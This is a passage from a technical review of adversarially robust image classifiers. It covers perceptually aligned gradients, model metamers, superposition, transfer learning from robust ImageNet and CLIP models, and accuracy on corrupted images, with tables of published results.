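They also searched for pictures that maximise a single number in the representation. In the robust network, different starting pictures led to the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs. The test pictures with the highest values of that number also contained the pattern. In the standard network, the search mostly produced meaningless textures. Older methods get more legible pictures from standard networks by requiring the result to be smooth or natural-looking, which makes it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from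 the network.

### Why the features might be closer to ours

Tsipras and colleagues explain all this by a shared *invariance*, meaning a kind of change that makes no difference to the observer. People ignore small pixel changes, and robust training forces a model to ignore them too, so its features should become more like human ones.

The first step is roughly true at the usual budgets, as Bartoldson and colleagues' small study suggests. The second is only partly true, because even the best robust models misclassify many attacked pictures. But the conclusion does not follow from them. A classifier that used only a picture's average brightness would barely react to small pixel changes, yet it would be nothing like human vision.

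Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, have an explanation that does not involve human vision. Natural pictures make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values, and they treat this part as a curved surface, the *data manifold*. Moving along the surface turns one plausible picture into another, and moving off it adds something like static. At any picture, the gradient g of the model's output splits into a part along the surface and a part g_off at right angles to it:

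1. Add a small random change u, with variance σ² in every direction. The output changes by about g · u, so the expected squared change is σ²‖g‖².
2. Keep only the part of u that points off the surface. The expected squared change is now σ²‖g_off‖².
3. The share of the model's sensitivity that comes from static is therefore ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖², which is also the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface.

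Robust training penalises sensitivity to changes in every direction. The model needs some sensitivity along the surface formed by plausible pictures to tell classes apart, but it can lose sensitivity to changes off that surface, which look like static, without fitting its training pictures any worse. A model that ignores static must therefore have gradients that look like differences between plausible pictures.

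Their experiments with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 fit this account. As they strengthened robust training, sensitivity to static fell first, while sensitivity along the surface stayed about the same. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. They also compared the gradients with those of a diffusion model, which estimate how to make a picture more plausible. The similarity was highest at an intermediate level of robustness, so a more robust model can have less legible gradients. They measured the similarity with another neural network rather than human judges, which is a weakness. They also don't prove that robust training must work this way in deep networks.

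A gradient that looks clear to people can still be a poor explanation of a model's answer. Srinivas and colleagues point out that gradients can single out the important pixels only if the other pixels carry no information about the class. If backgrounds differ between classes, even an ideal classifier's gradients may not highlight the object. They also cite earlier work in which some explanation methods produced striking pictures that did not depend on the model's behavior.

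A legible gradient map does not prove that a model is robust, either. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, averaged a standard network's gradients over 50 noisy copies of each picture and removed the small values. Some of the resulting maps highlighted a bird's head and neck or the rear of an aeroplane, although the network had almost no robustness.

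### Images that match for a model but not for people

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used volunteers to test how closely networks match human perception. A *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same activity as a natural picture at some stage of a network. The researchers made each one by adjusting noise until the activity matched, without requiring the result to look natural. The network classifies both images the same way. Volunteers assigned each metamer to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

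People recognised metamers from the early stages of ten standard networks well, but their accuracy was close to chance on those from the last stages. Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable in all five robust vision networks in the first comparison, while training on random changes of the same size did not. The benefit mostly carried over to networks that recognise spoken words, but late-stage metamers from every model were still much less recognisable than natural images or sounds.

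In explaining this result, Feather and colleagues also identify the gap in the shared-invariance argument. Robustness requires a model to give the same answer to two pictures that look the same to people, but it doesn't require that two pictures which are the same to the model also look alike to people.

Across 26 vision models, more robust models tended to have more recognisable final-stage metamers (a correlation of 0.73), but this mostly reflected the difference between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older network. One filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal images, and the other had a first stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised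 the first network's metamers much more often. Feather and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable through some effect other than robustness itself.

Much of what standard networks ignore seems specific to each network. Other networks usually failed to recognise a standard ResNet-50's late-stage metamers, and the metamers that other networks did recognise were mostly the ones people recognised. Adversarial training made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also supports the view that these blind spots are network-specific, since late-stage metamers of single networks stayed unrecognisable but images matched to several networks at once could look natural.

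The choice of probe also affects the result. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search to find images that differ as much as possible from the original while leaving a network's response unchanged. For late stages of standard networks, other networks classified these images far more accurately than they classified metamers. A standard network's invariances therefore include many that leave images recognizable to other observers, and metamers may make the network look worse than it is.

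Brain recordings do not show a clear advantage for robust models either. Feather and colleagues found no significant link between how recognisable a model's metamers were and how well the model predicted brain responses. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine robust ImageNet models from RobustBench with recordings from two visual areas of macaque monkeys. It measured how closely two systems agree, picture by picture, on the evidence for one class over another. The robust models agreed strongly with each other despite their different architectures, but poorly with the monkeys. They had converged on a solution that differed from those of both standard networks and the brain.

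Broader comparisons give mixed results. According to *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), Hoak and colleagues studied 118 vision models in 2025 and found that more human-aligned models tended to be more robust to ℓ∞ attacks, but the relationship depended on how they measured alignment. The images on which Reznik and colleagues made robust models disagree are also evidence against a general match with human perception.

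### Training for legible gradients

If robust training makes gradients legible, training for legible gradients might make a model robust. Noack and colleagues tested this by adding two terms to the loss. One rewards the network when its gradient points in the same direction as a target map, and the other keeps the gradient small. Their targets came from networks that were already robust, smoothed by averaging over noisy copies. As controls, they used targets from a standard network and targets with the pixels scrambled. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results under a 40-step ℓ∞ attack of 8/255:

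| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00% | 0.01% |
| Small gradients, no target | 85.41% | 2.51% |
| Scrambled targets from a robust network | 85.70% | 1.87% |
| Targets from a standard network | 84.39% | 1.84% |
| Targets from a robust network | 85.69% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 80/255 | 90.34% | 25.37% |

The direction of the gradient matters, because targets from a robust network worked much better than just keeping gradients small. Noack and colleagues attribute this to the targets' legibility, because unsmoothed targets from the same robust network gave only 8.2%. But smoothed targets from a standard network did no better than scrambled ones, so the trained network may mainly have been copying a robust model.

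Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided this circularity. They took target gradients from a diffusion model, or simply pointed each gradient from the training picture towards one arbitrary picture of the class in question. Neither method uses a robust classifier or attacked pictures. They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

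| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Towards one picture per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Diffusion-model gradients | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Giving the gradient term more weight made the gradients more legible and the models more robust. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, diffusion-model gradients beat adversarial training by almost 20 points in standard accuracy and at least 15 in robust accuracy.

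These experiments show that shaping gradients can produce real robustness, but it is less clear that resemblance to human perception is the reason. An arbitrary picture of a horse is a crude guide to what a person would change to make a dog look like a horse, yet such targets gave most of the ℓ2 robustness. On Srinivas and colleagues' account, the robustness may arise because any target made from natural pictures leaves less of the gradient pointing towards noise.

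Some interpretability researchers argue that the study of interpretability is inseparable from the study of adversarial examples. Methods that make a network more interpretable often make it more robust, and vice versa. Someone who understands a network should be able to design inputs that fool it, which gives a practical test of that understanding. A successful attack also reveals something about what the network relies on. These are good reasons to study the two together, but they do not establish that a robust model is easy to understand, and the metamer results show that much about one can remain alien to humans.

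### Superposition as a possible common cause

A more recent proposal would explain why robust models are easier to interpret, and also why they lose accuracy. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d features at right angles to each other. *Superposition* means representing more features than that, by letting their directions overlap. If feature i has activity aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

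aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

Interference is the sum of what other features add to the reading of feature j. Suppose that 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. If three of them are active on a normal picture, each at strength 1, they add 0.3 to the reading. An adversary who can raise each of the 100 by only 0.05 adds 0.5, ten times as much as raising feature j alone by 0.05.

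Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it increases when each feature is active less often. They found that more superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that adversarial training reduced both. Superposition does not fully explain vulnerability, however, because the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict.

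In real networks, they could test only how robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They trained *sparse autoencoders*, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time, on ImageNet ResNet-18 models with ℓ2 training budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They found smaller reconstruction errors in the more robust models and interpreted this as less superposition. Attacked pictures also activated more features, with the average at the last stage rising from 126 on unaltered pictures to 351 under PGD. Nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real network, so they could not check whether reducing it would make the network robust.

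Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on a small artificial classifier from the overlaps between its class directions. PGD's attacks pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Attacks on image classifiers also showed the predicted structure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

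If superposition is a major cause, robust models would be less accurate because they have room for fewer features, and easier to interpret because those features overlap less. But the loss of features may come first. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of small network and found that adversarial training makes it drop features, particularly those that interfere most with others. On this account, adversarial training discards the non-robust features, and superposition then falls because fewer features are left to represent.

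## Transfer learning to new tasks

Someone who needs a classifier for a new task rarely has a million labelled pictures to train it on. The usual solution is transfer learning, which adapts a network that has already learned a large *source* task, most often ImageNet, to the new *target* task. Two versions are common:

- *Fixed-feature transfer* keeps the network's weights and trains only a new last layer, a linear classifier that works from the old network's representation of each picture.
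- *Full-network transfer* starts from the old weights and trains all of them on the target task. It takes more computation and usually gives higher accuracy.

Before 2020, there were good reasons to expect either robust or standard source models to lead to higher standard accuracy on the target task. Standard models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better, and robust models have lower ImageNet accuracy. But ImageNet accuracy only measures how well a model's features separate 1,000 particular classes. If robust features are closer to the ones people use, they might be more useful for other tasks.

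### Twelve target tasks

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared standard and robust versions of a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50, and ResNet-50s twice and four times as wide. The robust models had ℓ2 training budgets between 0.01 and 5. For each target task, one set of random seeds served to choose the best budget, and a separate set served to measure its accuracy. These are the results for the best architecture of each kind:

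| Target task | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Full network, standard | Full network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (models) | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
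| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
| Cars (models) | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |
| Flowers (species) | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Food (dishes) | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Pets (breeds) | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |

With fixed features, the robust models beat the standard ones on every task, by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, but by less than a quarter of a point on textures, flowers and pets. With full-network transfer, their largest lead was three points, and they tied with the standard models on cars and were very slightly behind on flowers and pets.

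Salman and colleagues also used ResNet-50s as starting points for systems that locate objects in pictures or trace their outlines. On all three benchmarks, the best of several robust starting points beat their standard ResNet-50. However, a slightly different standard ResNet-50, the one the software's settings were designed for, beat the best robust one on one benchmark by 0.07 points of average precision.

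### How robust the winning models were

The robust models in this comparison were trained with many different budgets, and most of the best-scoring ones had almost standard training. In the detailed fixed-feature results, the best robust score on nine of the 12 tasks comes from a budget of 0.05 or less. The networks take pictures with 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so a change of length 0.05, spread evenly, moves each value by about a thirtieth of one brightness step. The ImageNet budget on RobustBench, 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, allows changes more than 100 times as long.

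The result is very different when the budget is fixed in advance. At a budget of 3, the robust ResNet-50's fixed features were better than the standard one's on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Aircraft, but worse on the other nine tasks by 1.5 to 11.3 points.

The full-network results for six other architectures, all trained at a budget of 3, are similar. Salman and colleagues trained these models to test whether accuracy on the source task still matters when robustness is held fixed. It does. ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy for the robust models, compared with 79% for the standard ones, although on four of the seven data sets they checked, the relation was weaker for the robust models. These results also include 42 matched comparisons with no tuning of the budget. The robust model did better in all 12 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but in only one of the 30 on the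 other five data sets, by 0.1 points.

Chance may also have helped the robust models. The separate seeds protect against a lucky transfer run, but there seems to have been only one source model for each architecture and budget. On textures, the standard ResNet-50's fixed features gave 68.1%, while those of the models trained at budgets of 0.01 and 0.03 gave 70.2% and 67.5%. Such small budgets are unlikely to cause a rise and then a fall of more than two points, so the variation probably comes from the source models' training runs. This variation favors the robust side, because its result is the best of many models, while the standard side had only one model per architecture.

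One standard model looks especially unlucky. These are fixed-feature accuracies on CIFAR-100:

| Network | Standard | Budget 0.01 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57.94% | 60.06% | 79.43% |
| Twice as wide | 60.14% | 59.52% | 80.61% |
| Four times as wide | 57.68% | 72.88% | 81.08% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robust models keep improving as networks get wider, while standard models stop improving. But training with a perturbation budget of 0.01 improves the widest network by 15 points and changes the narrower ones by about two at most. A problem with the widest standard model is a more likely explanation than such a large effect from such a small change in training. If the model trained at 0.01 replaced it as the baseline, the best robust model would lead by less than one point on every task except CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Cars. Every architecture shows large gains on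 the two CIFAR sets, so those gains do not depend on the widest standard model.

### Why the best budget varies

Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget ε depends on how finely the target classes differ. They imagine pictures that are black except for one pixel, whose value is 0 in one class and δ in the other. A standard model's features should separate the two classes however small δ is. A robust model has learned to ignore changes of size up to ε, so if δ is smaller than ε, its features will hardly differ between the classes. Distinguishing similar bird species may depend on such small details, and would then need a small ε.

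CIFAR images are at the other extreme, since they must be enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels across to fit an ImageNet network. Each original pixel becomes a block of about 7 × 7, so a difference of δ in the original has an ℓ2 length of about 7δ after enlargement, which a robust model can detect more easily.

To test the idea, they shrank the pictures in all 12 data sets to 32 × 32 and enlarged them again. The best budget for the ResNet-50's fixed features was now between 1 and 5 on every task. The change is large enough to reverse the comparison between a standard ResNet-50 and one trained at a budget of 3:

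| Target task | Original pictures, standard | Original pictures, robust | Shrunk pictures, standard | Shrunk pictures, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 94.77% | 79.63% | 94.81% |
| Aircraft | 37.27% | 39.32% | 15.87% | 28.59% |
| Birdsnap | 48.35% | 37.10% | 13.85% | 22.98% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21% | 75.42% | 42.73% | 59.79% |
| Food | 65.49% | 58.90% | 36.46% | 46.45% |
| Pets | 90.92% | 82.54% | 53.98% | 69.43% |

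Shrinking a picture removes fine detail. A standard network's features apparently depend on that detail and become much less useful without it, while a strongly robust network loses less because it relied on the detail less. Salman and colleagues treat resolution as only a crude measure of how fine the differences between classes are, and do not consider the test conclusive. But it suggests that the large gains on CIFAR have more to do with the pictures being blurry than with robust features being better in general.

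### Whether the benefit comes from robustness

If robust features do well on CIFAR because they ignore fine detail, other ways of making a network ignore it should also help. In *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this by blurring ImageNet pictures, or shrinking and then enlarging them, during training. Transfer to CIFAR-10 improved, although the networks became less robust on ImageNet.

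They argue that transfer improves because of regularisation, and that adversarial training is only one form of it. Let F be the set of feature extractors that training can choose from. For each member of F, find the lowest loss that a new last layer can reach on the source task and the lowest it can reach on the target task. Let d(F) be the largest difference between the two. Then

target loss ≤ source loss + d(F)

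Restricting F to fewer members can lower d(F) but cannot raise it, because fewer candidates remain for the largest difference. The restriction can also raise the source loss, so the bound does not guarantee higher accuracy on the target task. The argument does not depend on robustness. An adversary can turn a picture into an implausible one that would not occur in either task, and a network's behaviour on such pictures affects its robustness but not its accuracy on either task.

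In experiments with ResNet-18 networks, transfer sometimes improved as robustness fell. Forcing the last layer's weights to be large during training, which makes the features smaller, had this effect, and the correlation between transfer and robustness was about −0.9.

The main weakness of these experiments is that Xu and colleagues mostly report target accuracy minus source accuracy, compared with the same difference for a standard model. A network that lost ten points on ImageNet and gained nothing on CIFAR-10 would score +10. They also report target accuracy alone, and by that measure most of the restrictions still beat standard training at some strength and a few beat adversarial training. This is enough to show that a network can transfer better without being more robust.

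The effect on transfer still depends on the kind of restriction. In the same experiments, training on rotated or shifted pictures had no clear effect. Salman and colleagues found that, on every data set they compared, robust models transferred better than models trained to ignore texture.

### Small target data sets

Transfer learning is most useful when labelled pictures of the target task are scarce. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, tested this with ResNet-50s from ImageNet, retraining the last layer and up to nine of the blocks of layers before it. Their main robust model had an ℓ2 budget of 3 and an ImageNet accuracy of 57.90%, compared with 76.13% for the standard model. With three blocks retrained, it did better on all three of these targets:

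| Target training pictures | SVHN, standard / robust | CIFAR-10, standard / robust | CIFAR-100, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.50% / 37.90% | 48.49% / 51.89% | 7.97% / 8.54% |
| 400 | 37.30% / 61.97% | 66.84% / 71.65% | 18.57% / 21.74% |
| 1,600 | 62.14% / 77.84% | 79.74% / 83.76% | 37.88% / 45.64% |
| 6,400 | 82.63% / 90.46% | 87.28% / 90.91% | 62.26% / 66.10% |
| All | 95.33% / 96.02% | 95.36% / 95.86% | 78.49% / 79.24% |

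The robust model's lead on SVHN reached 25 points with 400 pictures and fell below one point with the whole data set. With that much data there was little reason to use transfer, since a network trained on SVHN from scratch reached 96.53%. The robust model also learned faster. With 3,200 target pictures, it was ahead on all six target data sets after 11 passes through the pictures. Retraining takes the same amount of computation for both kinds of model, and anyone can download the robust source model, so only its makers have to do the extra computation for adversarial training.

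This evidence is stronger than the search over budgets in one respect, because a single robust model beat the standard one on every task. But all six target data sets (SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST) consist of tiny pictures, where a robust advantage would be expected from the shrinking test. Utrera and colleagues found the same advantage on Caltech-101 after reducing its pictures to 32 × 32, with 83.7% for the robust model and 79.1% for the standard one. On the original Caltech-101 pictures, the fixed features of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 were slightly worse at this budget than the standard network's. These results therefore don't establish that a strongly robust model is the better start for a small set of sharp photographs.

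They also trained a source model on pictures with random noise instead of adversarial attacks. It transferred better than the standard model on all six targets, but not as well as the adversarially trained models. Some of the benefit therefore does not depend on adversarial attacks, which fits the argument about regularisation.

### A contrary result

A year earlier, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, had found the opposite. They moved a standard and a robust ResNet-50 from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and trained only the last layer. The standard model reached 90.49% accuracy and the robust one 88.33%. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 72.84% and 68.88%.

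Utrera and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the threat model, because Shafahi and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 5/255. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ℓ∞-robust ResNet-50s of Salman and colleagues also transferred far better than their standard one. The model trained against changes of up to 4/255 reached 93.35%, compared with 78.16% for the standard model. The larger discrepancy is between the two groups' standard models. With the same architecture, source task, target task and type of transfer, one laboratory got 90.49% and the other got under 80%. Measured against the higher figure, the 15-point lead of the best robust ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 would shrink to about four. The groups used different training schedules for the last layer, but neither paper explains such a large gap.

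When the source images were as small as the target images, the robust models did much worse than the standard ones. In transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, fixed features from a standard network gave 83.05% accuracy, and those from a robust network gave 72.05%. In transfer from one half of the CIFAR-100 classes to the other, the figures were 71.44% and 58.48%. The standard network had been trained on images with as little detail as the target images, so it did not have to adapt to blurrier ones.

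### Whether robustness survives the transfer

Shafahi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the new classifier would also be robust without adversarial training on the target task. With fixed features, it was partly robust. Their robust ImageNet network classified about 27% of pictures correctly under a 20-step attack of 5/255, and the CIFAR-10 classifier built on it classified 22.66% correctly under the same attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that, among ordinary and self-supervised networks, those more vulnerable on ImageNet were usually also more vulnerable with a newly trained last layer.

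Retraining more of the network on unaltered pictures destroys the robustness. Shafahi and colleagues reset and retrained the last part of a robust CIFAR network, and then larger and larger parts of it. Robustness stayed the same while they changed only the final layers and then dropped suddenly. To retrain a whole network without this loss, they added a penalty to the usual loss:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖R(x) − R₀(x)‖₂

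R(x) is the network's current representation of a picture and R₀(x) is the representation it had before the transfer. The penalty weight λ determines how closely the network must stick to its old features. They transferred a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10, testing it with a 20-step ℓ∞ attack of 8/255:

| Transfer method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full network, λ = 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
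| Full network, λ = 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| Full network, λ = 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| Full network, λ = 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| Full network, λ = 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Fixed features | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| Fixed features, standard source | 83.05% | 0.00% |

With almost no penalty, the network was the most accurate in the table but kept practically none of its robustness. At λ = 0.005, it was as robust as with fixed features and about seven points more accurate. Robust accuracies would probably be lower than these under AutoAttack.

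The transfer method that gives the highest accuracy therefore removes the source model's robustness. Someone who wants both can retrain on attacked versions of the target pictures, which takes several times as much computation. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares kinds of source model for this adversarial retraining. Shafahi and colleagues found that with very few pictures per class, keeping a robust model's features fixed gave better standard and robust accuracy than adversarial retraining did. With more pictures, adversarial retraining gave the more robust classifier.

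In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked robustness throughout retraining. They adapted a vision transformer to five data sets with seven methods, from training only the last layer to training every weight, and attacked it throughout with ℓ∞ changes of 1/255. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy rose quickly to about 90% with most methods. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% after some 400 updates and then fell to about 10%. It fell slightly more slowly with methods that keep the old weights fixed and train small additions in or around the attention layers, which relate the patches of a picture to one another.

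However, the transformer had received only standard training. The early rise came while the new, randomly initialized parts of the network were still learning to classify, and the later fall affected only the slight robustness that an ordinary network has at a very small perturbation budget. Li and colleagues leave adversarially trained source models to future work, so their results do not show how fast such a model would lose its robustness.

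### Today's large pretrained models

The 2020 experiments used convolutional networks trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures. Many people now start from much larger models, such as CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions. A brief search found no matched comparison of how well robust and standard versions of such models transfer to new classification tasks, either by training a new last layer or by retraining the whole model, though one may exist.

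The nearest tests use CLIP without retraining. In *zero-shot* classification, CLIP handles a new task by choosing the class name that best fits each picture. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that standard CLIP has an average zero-shot accuracy of 62.03% on 14 data sets, but 0.05% under AutoAttack with a budget of only 1/255. Making CLIP robust usually lowers its standard accuracy, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports some loss in robust CLIP models across 13 data sets.

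Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, compared two ways of making such a model robust. The cheap way is a short period of adversarial training on ImageNet, starting from the finished CLIP. Two methods, TeCoA and FARE, do this. The expensive way is to attack the pictures throughout the original training, which produced their model ΔCLIP. In this table, the attack budget is 4/255, and ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs selected because they fooled a standard network:

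| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Finding a picture's caption | ImageNet under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.5% | 70.8% | 56.4% | – |
| CLIP, higher resolution | 76.6% | 77.5% | 58.0% | 0% |
| CLIP architecture, other data (OpenCLIP) | 72.8% | 46.5% | 59.7% | – |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 74.9% | 19.8% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| CLIP with FARE | 70.8% | 23.7% | 45.9% | 35.4% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 46.1% | 68.4% | 60.0% |

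TeCoA and FARE start from the model in the first row and keep its architecture, so they can be compared with it fairly directly. Both lost over 45 points on ImageNet-A and at least ten on caption retrieval. Wang and colleagues suspect that the short training made both models overfit to ImageNet. TeCoA's ImageNet score understates the damage because TeCoA was trained on ImageNet's labels.

ΔCLIP did much better, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it could replace ordinary CLIP in many cases. But it is a larger network than the standard models in the table and was trained on a different collection of over a billion pictures, partly with machine-written captions. The data alone can make a large difference. In the OpenCLIP row, the same architecture scored 24 points lower on ImageNet-A after training on another collection. Neither ΔCLIP's lead in finding captions nor its 31-point deficit on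 ImageNet-A against the higher-resolution CLIP can therefore be attributed to robustness.

On one task, robust versions of large models did beat the standard models they came from. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested how often models matched people's choices about which of two pictures looks more like a third. After adversarial training on ImageNet at 4/255, CLIP and two self-supervised models, DINO and DINOv2, all matched people's choices on unaltered pictures more often than before. Robust features may suit this task particularly well because a model does better at it by ignoring differences that people ignore. The same insensitivity is a disadvantage for telling 500 species of bird apart.

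## Accuracy when the data change

The accuracies so far mostly come from test pictures that resemble the training pictures. The data a model receives in use often differ from its training data, and this difference is called a *distribution shift*. Researchers usually measure its effect by the model's accuracy on the shifted pictures, with no adversary involved. Robust models usually start with lower standard accuracy, so it also helps to compare the share of standard accuracy that each model keeps.

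The answer depends on the kind of shift:

- *Artificial corruption*: software adds noise, blur, fog or similar damage to ordinary test pictures.
- *New data*: someone collects fresh pictures of the same classes from a similar source.
- *A broken cue*: something that went along with the class in training, such as the background, no longer does.

In all three cases, the correct answer is still one of the classes the model was trained to recognize. Inputs outside those classes raise a separate question about the model's confidence.

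### Corrupted pictures

Most corruption research uses CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage), each at five strengths, to the standard test images. A model's *corruption accuracy* is its average accuracy over all 75 combinations.

The published results conflict. Croce and colleagues found that robust models tend to do significantly better than standard ones on CIFAR-10-C, especially models trained against ℓ2 changes. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports much lower accuracy for robust models on ImageNet-C. A robust ResNet-50 scored 29.1%, compared with 39.2% for a standard one, and a robust ResNet-152 scored 35.0%, compared with 45.0%.

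Results for individual corruptions show where the two data sets agree. The CIFAR-10-C figures below come from *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021), which tested ResNet-34s only at the highest corruption strength. The ImageNet-C figures are for Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50s, averaged over all five strengths. Both robust networks were adversarially trained with ℓ∞ perturbations.

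| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, standard / robust | ImageNet-C, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 34.8% / 80.2% | 29.3% / 20.5% |
| Defocus blur | 59.9% / 77.7% | 38.7% / 21.4% |
| Glass blur | 49.0% / 77.1% | 26.8% / 30.8% |
| Snow | 73.3% / 83.5% | 32.5% / 24.4% |
| Fog | 67.0% / 41.0% | 45.8% / 5.8% |
| Low contrast | 36.8% / 16.1% | 39.1% / 7.8% |
| Pixelation | 42.9% / 86.0% | 44.8% / 53.4% |
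| JPEG compression | 75.8% / 89.4% | 53.4% / 56.3% |
| All 15 | 57.8% / 73.8% | 39.2% / 29.1% |

On both data sets, the robust network is much worse in fog and at low contrast, and better on pixelated and compressed pictures. Fog and low contrast account for nearly half of the robust ResNet-50's total shortfall against the standard network on ImageNet-C. Much of the rest follows from its lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was 60.5%, against 75.2% for the standard network. On corrupted pictures, the robust network kept 48% of its accuracy on unaltered pictures and the standard network kept 52%, a gap of four points, compared with ten points in accuracy on the corrupted pictures themselves.

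Yi and colleagues also report that ℓ2 training raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 15.0% to 36.3%. I doubt this result, because the 15.0% baseline seems too low. Their standard ResNet-34 was only two points less accurate on unaltered pictures than Rusak and colleagues' standard ResNet-50, which scored 39.2% on ImageNet-C.

Robust models are also less accurate on MNIST-C, which applies a somewhat different set of corruptions to the MNIST digits. Rusak and colleagues measured 86.9% accuracy for a standard network and 75.6% for the robust network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture. The gap was largest for changes in brightness, where the standard network scored 88% and the robust one 27%. The gap was smaller for a network trained against ℓ2 changes, which scored 87.0%, compared with 89.8% for its standard counterpart.

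### Why the corruption results conflict

The training budget explains much of the disagreement. Earlier researchers had mostly downloaded robust models trained at the usual benchmark budgets. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained their own ResNet-18s and varied the budget, ε. On CIFAR-10-C, standard training gave 74.5% accuracy, a budget of 1/255 gave 82.7%, and the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%. A small budget makes the network less sensitive to corruptions and lowers standard accuracy only slightly, but at 8/255 the loss of standard accuracy cancels the benefit. Yi and colleagues saw the same rise and fall as they increased the budget.

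With the budget tuned for each method, Kireev and colleagues obtained these results, where ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with a tenth of the classes:

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
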